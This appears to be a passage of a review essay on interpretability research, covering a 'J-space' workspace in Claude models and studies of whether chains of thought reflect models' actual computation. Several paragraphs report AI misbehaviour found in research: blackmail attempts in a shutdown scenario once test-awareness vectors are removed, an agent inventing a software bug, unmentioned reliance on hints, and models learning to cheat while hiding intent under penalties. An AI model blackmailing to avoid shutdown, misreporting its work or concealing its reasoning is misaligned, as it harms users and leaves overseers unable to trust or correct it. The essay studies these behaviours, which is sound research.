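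These results are unsurprising, because the vectors were chosen for their effect on what a model says. A better test compares the vectors with the rest of the network's information about the same concept. The team recorded how the model's activations changed when a prompt asked about a concept, and split the change into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while an equally strong swap of the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

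To test directed modulation, the team had Sonnet copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens and then, at higher layers, "seven". Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often, but still more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it, so some of the apparent control may come only from the mention. The arithmetic is better evidence of control, because the prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven".

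### From eight legs to six

One of the reasoning tests used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the unstated item with a random one of the same kind. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

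The "spider" vector might contain a trace of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the team also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the unstated item took effect earlier, typically by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it works out the number of legs.

They also built a representation of each unstated item without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the item in different ways. They split this representation as before and tried each part on 90 prompts. The J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, and the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they prevented the item's J-space vectors from changing, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of its effect came from putting the item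 back into the J-space. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning, because the representation was built without the lens.

The lens can show several steps of a calculation in order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which has the intermediate results 21 (4 + 17) and 42 (21 × 2). None of the three numbers showed up in the first third of the network. 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Separate tests that altered activations confirmed that each number mattered at about the layers where the lens had found it. In four-hop questions, Liu and colleagues had found answers appearing before the intermediate steps, but those answers may have been easier to guess than 49.

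The J-space also held planned rhymes, like those Lindsey and colleagues had found with circuit tracing. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed the end of Sonnet's next line from "coming fight" to "morning light".

### One concept, many uses

If the J-space works like a shared workspace, swapping one concept for another should change the answers to many different questions about it. The team made the same swap in the J-space, from "France" to "China", for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time.

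They then tried sixteen such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps per function. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. At double strength it succeeded in 101, or 53 per cent. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them within it in directions that don't match the lens's vectors for number words. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so the evidence for a shared format is good for countries but weak for numbers.

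### What works without the J-space

To test selectivity, the team gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it.

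Other information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. A model that continues text with fixed line widths has to track the length of each line. No count appeared in the lens while Sonnet did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move its line breaks. When the team asked Sonnet for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

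The team also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. At every position across a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. Widening the band removed more of the contents. They tested Sonnet on fourteen tasks, most of which fell into two groups.

| Almost unaffected, even by heavy removal | Badly impaired |
|---|---|
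| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation and summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Trivia questions |
| | Writing sonnets |

Heavy removal reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions to nearly zero. Sonnet did much worse than an intact Haiku on the other tasks in the right-hand column.

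On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space hurt Sonnet's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues explain that writing puts the intermediate results in the text, so the J-space doesn't have to hold them.

The table only roughly fits a division between reasoning and routine. Performance fell on trivia questions, which mostly require recall, but not on the exam questions. Producing an answer seems to depend on the J-space more than choosing one from a list does, possibly because J-lens vectors are, by definition, directions that lead to words. Deleting them might damage the wording of an answer a few tokens ahead as well as the reasoning behind it. The swaps are less open to this objection, since Sonnet still wrote fluently after them and changed only the answers that depended on the swapped concept.

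### Unspoken objections

Some words in the J-space seem to comment on the model's own behaviour. The team asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its answer for it, giving the opposite choice. Right after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when the imposed choice matched the preference, when the imposed statement was a factual error, and in the base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Sonnet still went on to argue for the imposed choice in 88 per cent of cases.

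In another test, the model was told to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent. The figures for the base model were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think *about* the concept.

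Gurnee and colleagues propose only tentatively that the model detects its failure to keep the concept out, because they have not shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction alone might produce them. Comparing trials in which the model kept the concept out could test this, but there were hardly any with these prompts.

Safety tests revealed other unspoken assessments. In one test, the model reads company emails that contain a plan to shut it down and material it could use for blackmail. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet's J-space early in the prompt. When the team deleted the vectors for such words, the share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs after the deletion and in none before it.

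The team also tried to change a model's reasoning by training only what it would say if interrupted. They stopped Haiku partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. Later they gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had fallen from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the vectors for ethics-related words raised the score to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely by putting those concepts into the J-space.

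### Repeating the experiments on other models

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who earlier worked on the Othello and clock-arithmetic networks, wrote the one that includes new experiments. He built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages.

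Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the finer claims about its structure. On Qwen, swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling the model to think of something worked moderately well. The tests with several languages replicated, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not. He thinks this may be because he made mistakes in his set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

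Nanda's two-hop results also raise doubts about whether the models reason in steps. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could identify France and then look up its capital. But it might instead combine general French associations with the idea of a capital city, without taking the steps in order. In that case, swapping "France" would work no better than swapping "Paris". Swapping the country worked better in Claude's middle layers, so Nanda considers this explanation unlikely for Claude. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that his questions were too easy and involved pairs that the network already represents in similar ways.

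He also doubts the blackmail test. The words the team deleted also appear in the model's written reasoning, so a model that can't write "fictional" may reason differently regardless of what it had already recognised. He thinks several theories of how models work could have suggested the reflection training, so its success is little evidence for this one.

In September, Wang and Reid reran the experiments on the same Qwen model with 1,000 passages in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). Swaps changed the model's report in 69 per cent of trials and its two-hop answer in 52 per cent. The test of one swap across many functions succeeded in 42 per cent of 192 trials, close to Anthropic's 40 per cent. These figures make it unlikely that the main effects are specific to Claude, though a success rate for two-hop swaps doesn't by itself rule out Nanda's alternative.

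The lens also works on much smaller models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports steering 19 open models (410 million to 14 billion weights) along their J-lens vectors. In 18 of them, this made the chosen word the model's top prediction at least 92 per cent of the time. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar division between early and late layers in a model that also processes images. These results concern the lens and the layout of the J-space, and do not show whether smaller models reason with its contents.

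### Whether it is a workspace

The second assessment comes from Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study the possibility of consciousness in AI. They separate three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream also connects separate specialised modules, as the theory says it does in the brain.

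Butlin and colleagues think the experiments strongly support the first claim. They find suggestive evidence for the second, including a small group of attention heads that preferentially copy J-space contents from one position to another. However, the lens selects directions with wide effects on the model's output, so it would probably find influential directions even if they worked by unrelated mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues agree, on the third claim, that they have not found separate modules.

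Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, are more enthusiastic. They say a conscious machine needs global availability, which is the ability to select information and use it flexibly for any task. It also needs self-monitoring, which is the ability to obtain information about its own states, such as its errors and the limits of its knowledge, and reason with it. They consider the first requirement met but see only preliminary signs of the second.

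Anthropic ran further tests in response to their questions. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, in a step called ignition. To look for ignition in the model, the team fed it a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it represented one country or the other, switching sharply as the proportions changed.

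Another test used passages that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. The model was asked to name either the concept or something else of the same kind, such as another country. Deleting the concept's vector from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when asked for something else, it named the concept by mistake about five times as often. The model apparently has to represent France before it can avoid saying "France".

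Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Many of the 25 are aspects of one idea. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the lens soon showed many animals, including some it had not yet read.

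The largest difference they see between the brain and a language model is recurrence. In the brain, loops of activity sustain a thought for as long as it is needed, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Successive layers can do some of what the loops do, and the model also takes in the text it has written as input. Wang and Reid tested whether loops matter with two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro goes through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers sixteen times. Both had a J-space that the researchers could read and alter. But Ouro rebuilt the contents on each pass, so the researchers had to keep applying an edit through every remaining pass for it to have an effect. Repeating layers therefore neither creates nor prevents this kind of workspace. It also doesn't fully reproduce the brain's loops, which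 keep going without new input.

### Words without grammar

The lens can only find concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which a person has to combine. Other concepts may not show up at all. Which concepts the lens finds therefore depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda found that these became active when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when his team pushed its activations away from those phrases, it sometimes praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. He calls the finding preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar concepts that the lens cannot find.

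It is also unclear whether the lower third of the network really lacks such concepts, because the lens might miss them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. The lens replaces all the layers above with one linear step, and the error from ignoring their curvature could make it fail in the early layers.

A list of words also leaves out how they are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the J-space has some relational structure that their lens misses. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for it by altering the J-space in three models and checking whether they changed which thing they assigned to which role. They did not, although control experiments showed that the method could detect an effect. In two of them, the same directions did influence what the model *said*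 about roles. The lens may therefore show a model's description of who did what, while the model uses something else to work it out.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness and that none of the paper's controls addresses this. His objection may be fair for consciousness, which the experiments don't measure. The claims about reasoning are easier to refute, because each swap should produce a particular answer, and many of the swaps failed.

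One later experiment contradicted the prediction that flexible reasoning goes through the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model accepted in a task that required it to weigh evidence. The rate was 46.7 per cent without intervention. Swapping the J-space part of the activation left it between 45 and 46.7 per cent, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero. Changing the J-space therefore had almost no effect on the decision, although the J-space contained words at that point that read like a commentary on it, including "but", "incorrectly" and "instead".

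## Whether the written chain of thought is the thinking

Like the words in the J-space, a reasoning model's chain of thought may be only a commentary on a decision that the network makes elsewhere. People easily take it for the model's thinking because it reads like a person working through a problem.

Researchers who call the written chain of thought the model's thinking may mean that writing the steps improves the answers, that the steps cause the answer, or that the steps describe the process that produced it. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one may not support the others. Writing out a calculation may help a student because each line feeds into the next, or only because writing slows her down. A manager who has already chosen a candidate can write a report full of reasons that played no part in the choice.

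| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing steps improves answers | Compare accuracy with and without the steps | Replace the steps with meaningless tokens |
| The steps cause the answer | Remove or alter a step and measure the change in the answer's probability | Repeat the test with the earlier steps altered too |
| The steps describe the process | Find something that influenced the answer and check whether the text mentions it | Confirm that the answer changes without that influence |

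A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what happens inside the model. In Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell says that reasoning models do get more answers right, but that their chains of thought aren't necessarily faithful, and that people can delete much of the text without making the answers worse.

### Dots in place of words

Written reasoning steps could improve a model's answer through their content or by allowing more computation. Each extra token adds a position at which the network can process the question again before it answers. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add these positions without any words.

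*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) traces the history of tests that replace the chain of thought with filler tokens. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried dots in commercial models and found no benefit. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small networks could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for it. Later models can use filler tokens without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent.

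Brauer and colleagues studied what a model computes while it reads the dots. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 per cent on these sums, but from 31 to 61 per cent on short systems of equations. Counting and reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't use information from later tokens when it processes earlier ones.

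The team read the activations at the dots with the logit lens. When the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the top layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly, but was missing when it answered wrongly, even though both numbers were still there. In those cases the model had found the facts but failed to combine them, much like the models with a compositionality gap.

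To check that the model used these activations, the team took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the activations at the dots in the first question with those from the second. The answer to the second question then rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13 per cent of cases. The activations at the dots therefore affect the answer, but they are rarely enough to determine it.

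A person reading the output would see only dots, but the activations were fairly easy to decode. The team built a procedure that lists the most prominent words and numbers at the filler positions and has another language model interpret the list. It recovered 82 to 94 per cent of the intermediate values without any labelled examples.

Dots can't fully replace written steps, because a dot can't carry a result from the network's top layers back to its lower ones. The next dot enters the network as just another dot, whereas a written "80" enters at the bottom, where every layer can use it. Brauer and colleagues found a matching difference when they compared DeepSeek's activations on 500 systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before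 the model wrote it down, so in that experiment the text seems to have followed the calculation step by step.

### Changing one step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the model's answer. They cut the chain of thought off right after the step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer it reaches with the full chain. Then they slightly altered the numbers in the step, recorded the probability again, and took the difference as the step's causal effect.

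One comparison is not enough, because a step may repeat something the earlier text already makes clear. The team therefore measures the effect twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils are left when someone removes 6 pencils from 8 boxes of 12. It writes "8 boxes hold 96" and then "Taking away 6 leaves 90". To test the second step, a researcher changes the 90 to 93. If the first step is intact, this might lower the probability of the answer 90 from 0.98 to 0.88, an effect of 0.10, because the model can still subtract 6 from 96 itself. If the researcher also changes the first step to "8 boxes hold 99", altering the second step might lower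 the probability from 0.60 to 0.06, an effect of 0.54. The second step therefore affects the answer much more when the first step is wrong. Its score is the average of the two effects, 0.32.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that the answer's probability changes by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and they were mixed in with steps that mattered, so a reader cannot skip straight to the ones that mattered.

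These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The model has to answer right after the step being tested, so an early step can score close to zero even if the model needed it to write the later ones. Near the start of a long solution, the right answer may be improbable with or without that step. Later steps scored higher on average, and the team accepts that its method can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

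To address part of this problem, the team ran a second experiment in which they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when the team deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. The remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones, so this result shows only that the finished text is redundant.

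The team then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. On new MATH problems, it wrote an average of 488 tokens instead of 732 and still got 88 per cent right. The cut in length is a third, although the paper describes it as 66 per cent. The model evidently learned to do without some of the steps it used to write.

Researchers can also change whether a model uses a step by altering the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for low-scoring steps from the average for high-scoring ones. They then tested it on cases where three smaller models had ignored an altered step and still answered correctly. Adding the direction to the activations for that step led to wrong answers in 18 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 4 per cent for a random direction. The wording of the step did not change,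 so a reader could not have told from it whether the model was using the step.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models performed nearly as well on calculation tasks when everything except numbers and symbols was removed from the chain of thought. The paper compares the remaining tokens to variables, the named slots in which a program stores intermediate results. These results don't have to be readable. Replacing each number with a single special token improved accuracy on one set of multiplication problems, though it reduced accuracy on another task with larger numbers.

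*State over Tokens* (2025) generalises this idea. It distinguishes reasoning *tokens*, which the model processes, from reasoning *text*, the meaning an English speaker takes from them. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass through the network to the next, and they could do this even if the text described the computation wrongly. On this view, the chain of thought can be part of the thinking without accurately describing it. The filler experiments also show that activations can hold some of the state even when the tokens are blank.

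### Wrong traces and right paths

It is hard to judge whether a chain of thought is correct when it runs to pages of loose English. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory avoided this problem by using mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks with half a billion weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for the path, and the path.

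The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to the fewest steps that could remain. A cell 9 steps from the start and at least 5 from the goal scores 14. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest score next. Every line of the record follows from these rules, so a program can check each line of a network's imitation.

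The networks often found a correct path after writing an invalid search. The team then trained other networks on records that paired each maze and its correct path with the search for a different maze. These networks did about as well as those trained on matching records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct paths, improved the paths but did not consistently improve the searches.

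Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that networks trained on a mixture of correct and swapped records did worse than networks trained on either kind alone. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the records may matter more than their meaning. They also gave a network trained on complex mazes an empty grid, which A* would solve with almost no work. The network often wrote an extremely long search and sometimes ran out of room, so the length of its text was a poor measure of the problem's difficulty.

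The swapped records show that training on meaningless steps can produce a capable solver. They don't show that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores them. Testing that would require altering the steps while the model is solving a problem, as Zhao and colleagues did. A small network trained only on mazes also differs from a language model, which has been trained on countless documents in which each line depends on the one before. Kambhampati's group did find a similar result with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. Those given further training on incorrect steps with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct steps. But in these experiments, too, the researchers changed the training data rather than the steps a model was using to solve a problem.

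### Influences the text leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought describes the process that produced the answer, researchers need to know something about that process in advance. One way is to introduce something that influences the answer. Suppose a model chooses B in a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the prompt includes a hint that the answer is C. The hint changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

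Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test at Anthropic in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues, reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had relied on. In many settings they mentioned these hints less than 20 per cent of the time, though in others they did so much more often. Miles Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023 that models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention biases planted in the prompt's worked examples. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also justified answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions, without any planted bias.

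When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, that is strong evidence that the text is incomplete. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the text doesn't contribute to the answer, since a model may use a short hint without writing anything down and still need to write out a long calculation. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Scott Emmons and others that this makes the text more dependable on harder tasks, because a model that must write to solve a problem struggles to hide what it is doing from someone who reads the text. That may not last if developers train the model to satisfy that reader. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that strongly penalising a model for suspicious text could teach it to cheat without revealing its intent.

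Researchers can also look for a model's decision before it starts writing its chain of thought. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models decide whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service). They trained linear probes to predict the model's choice from activations recorded just before the first token of the chain of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of questions.

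The probe's prediction before the chain of thought matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, writing the chain of thought may have changed the model's answer. The probe's predictions also became less accurate early in the chain of thought, then recovered.

The team then pushed the activations towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest pushes reversed the model's choice in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push. Pushes along an unrelated direction never reversed it. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. The model normally wrote that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it wrote the same thing, then reasoned that the user might want the volume set to 100 and called the volume control.

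When Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool, it often invented facts or intentions to support the new choice. In one set of questions, two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 of these switches, and they found such inventions in 53.

However, the steering evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote. Steering may have changed the decision at any point in the text, so the result doesn't show that the model had decided before writing. Steering also reversed Qwen's choice more often when the model wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly (62 per cent against 29 per cent in one comparison). If the text had no effect on the decision, writing it should have made little difference, though writing also gives steering more tokens to act on.

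The early activation that the probe detects may represent how easy the choice is rather than a decision already made, because the question often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool is available. An early decision about a volume control is also weak evidence that a model decides early on a long mathematical problem, where the answer may depend on calculations it has yet to do.

### Mumbling or reasoning

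Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from findings like these that people should stop reading the text as thought. They accept that the tokens improve answers and do not object to research on how they do so, but they deny that a reader can rely on the text to show the logical steps from question to answer. Some passages may make sense as reasoning because the model learned from human writing, but the team thinks this may be accidental and could fade as developers train models only on whether their answers are correct.

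Their alternative, which they call speculative, treats the tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

Training teaches the model to find a useful text A for each task, but the formula doesn't require A to make sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares this text to "mumblings", like the words people mutter to jog their memory. The right mumblings make approximate retrieval from the training text more likely to succeed. He also argues that describing one's reasoning step by step is harder than guessing the solution, so a model trained to predict text is unlikely to describe its reasoning.

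His group also worries about how chains of thought affect readers. In one of its studies, showing people a model's chain of thought or a summary of it made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. In another, DeepSeek R1's rambling chains were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret.

Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the model reasons as a person would. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model behind the unit distance proof had used anything beyond its own chain of thought, such as the proof checker Lean, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. He told sceptics to look at the chain of thought that OpenAI had released, but the company had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with help from another of its models. The summary may explain the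 mathematics well, but readers can't tell from it what the model wrote or which parts mattered.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their leading models, so outsiders can't check them. Much of the evidence against taking the text at face value therefore comes from small open models. The maze networks had half a billion weights, and the two models in the study of early decisions had 4 billion and 9 billion. Zhao's and Brauer's studies included open models with around a trillion weights, so their findings are harder to dismiss as peculiar to small models. Researchers on both sides told Quanta that failures in smaller models may not occur in the best commercial ones.

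Kambhampati's case against trusting the text is stronger than his case for approximate retrieval. The maze networks found paths through mazes they had never seen, even after training on irrelevant searches, so they must have computed something about each new maze. The models that read dots retrieved two numbers and added them. In both cases, the network computed an answer that the visible text did not explain. A misleading chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't reasoning.

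His argument that describing one's reasoning is harder than guessing also assumes that the model finishes reasoning before it describes its reasoning. When DeepSeek solved equations with written steps, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it, so writing the steps was part of solving the equations. This result is closer to Bubeck's picture, but it comes from short problems with steps in a fixed format. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much reason to keep their chains of thought faithful.

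### Classifying the steps

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, tried to replace the single word "reasoning" with a list of parts. They drew 28 elements from research on human thought and sorted them into four groups:

- properties that all valid reasoning needs, such as logical coherence
- controls, such as choosing a strategy or managing goals
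- ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause and effect or in order of time
- operations, such as breaking a problem into parts or working backwards from a goal

GPT-4.1 then scored each element in 192,212 chains of thought from 18 sources as absent, partly present or present. Most of the chains came from 16 open text models working on the same 10,597 problems. The 18,000 chains about images were less natural because many were templates that other models had polished. For comparison, the team recorded people thinking aloud as they solved 30 new problems, which gave 1,346 transcripts. The team also collected 450 chains from models on those 30 problems.

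Every element that people used also appeared in the models' text. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' text. This may be partly because people don't say everything they think, especially when a step is routine. The models also tended to start building a solution straight away, whereas successful attempts more often began by picking out the relevant features of the problem.

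The clearest difference between people and models was in how much less coherent their reasoning became when they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, people's logical coherence averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while the models' fell by only 0.18. People tend to sound confused when they are wrong, but a model can write a coherent argument for a wrong answer, so coherence is a poor guide to whether a model is right.

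These scores describe the text, which Kambhampati warns against treating as thought. A passage that sounds like working backwards from a goal counts as doing so, even if deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. The team also tested whether the patterns could influence answers, by turning the order of elements in successful chains into instructions and putting these in front of new problems. The five strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, such as moral dilemmas and case studies, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problems. Instructions derived from the taxonomy can therefore help a capable model, but the comparison was with no instructions at all. Equally detailed instructions in a different order would be a useful control.

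### Thoughts without words

Some researchers replace written steps with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds a vector back into itself. The vector may be the network's last activation or a blend of several possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. Developers say these vectors can be a more compact substitute for written reasoning and can even hold several lines of thought at once, but the evidence they report is usually accuracy and the number of tokens saved.

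Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set out what a vector must do to justify those claims. Take the question "Is 13 prime, and why?" A model might write out a correct explanation before concluding that 13 is prime. A vector that replaces the explanation needs four properties:

1. *Causality*: the model's next words have the same probabilities whether it receives the explanation or the vector.
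2. *Minimality*: the vector keeps what the answer needs and drops the rest. If the question began with a remark about Hamlet, the vector should not preserve it.
3. *Separability*: questions with different answers get distinguishable vectors. "Is 14 prime, and why?" differs by one character but needs a different vector.
4. *Stability*: two wordings of the same explanation give the same vector, and if the model would sometimes answer yes and sometimes no, the vector reflects this.

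For a finite set of possible inputs, Seddik and Fard prove that a model with the strict version of all four properties has valid latent thoughts, as they define them, and that any model with valid latent thoughts has all four properties. They also prove that none of the properties follows from the other three.

Real models can only approximate these conditions, so the audit uses measures that stand in for them. For causality, it compares the model's predictions after the written reasoning with its predictions after the vector, and calculates

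R = 1 − (error with the vector / error with nothing in its place)

If leaving out the reasoning gives an error of 2.0 and the vector reduces it to 0.5, R is 0.75, so the vector recovers three quarters of the text's effect. To pass, a vector's score must be closer to 1, the score of the written reasoning, than to the score of a random vector. The audit also tries the vector from a different question to show whether the benefit comes from the original question's content or from general information about the task.

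Seddik and Fard tested three training-free methods on five open models and 23 kinds of reasoning task. They tested three trained methods on school mathematics, using two small models, GPT-2 (released in 2019) and a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

| Method | Causality | Minimality | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods without training | No | No | No | No |
| CODI and SIM-CoT (trained) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
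| CoLaR (trained) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The vectors from the untrained methods gave the model little information that wasn't already in the question. CODI and SIM-CoT did much better, and answered more questions correctly when their vectors recovered more of the written reasoning. All six methods failed on minimality because their vectors held too little information about the answer. The stability result covers only half of the definition, since the audit checked whether a vector revealed that the model might give different answers but could not test different wordings.

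The definition deliberately leaves out whether a person can understand the vector. Ordinary text cannot meet the definition, because two wordings of the same explanation are different strings of tokens. A model that treats them as the same thought must do so in its activations.

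## Checking and correcting one's own answers

Before it answers, a reasoning model will often write "wait" or "let me check that" and go back over its work. Such a passage counts as self-checking only if it turns out differently when the work contains an error. People write these phrases when they suspect a mistake, but a model trained on human solutions could write them just because they appear in those solutions, and many of the steps a model writes have no effect on its answer.

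### Detecting, locating and correcting

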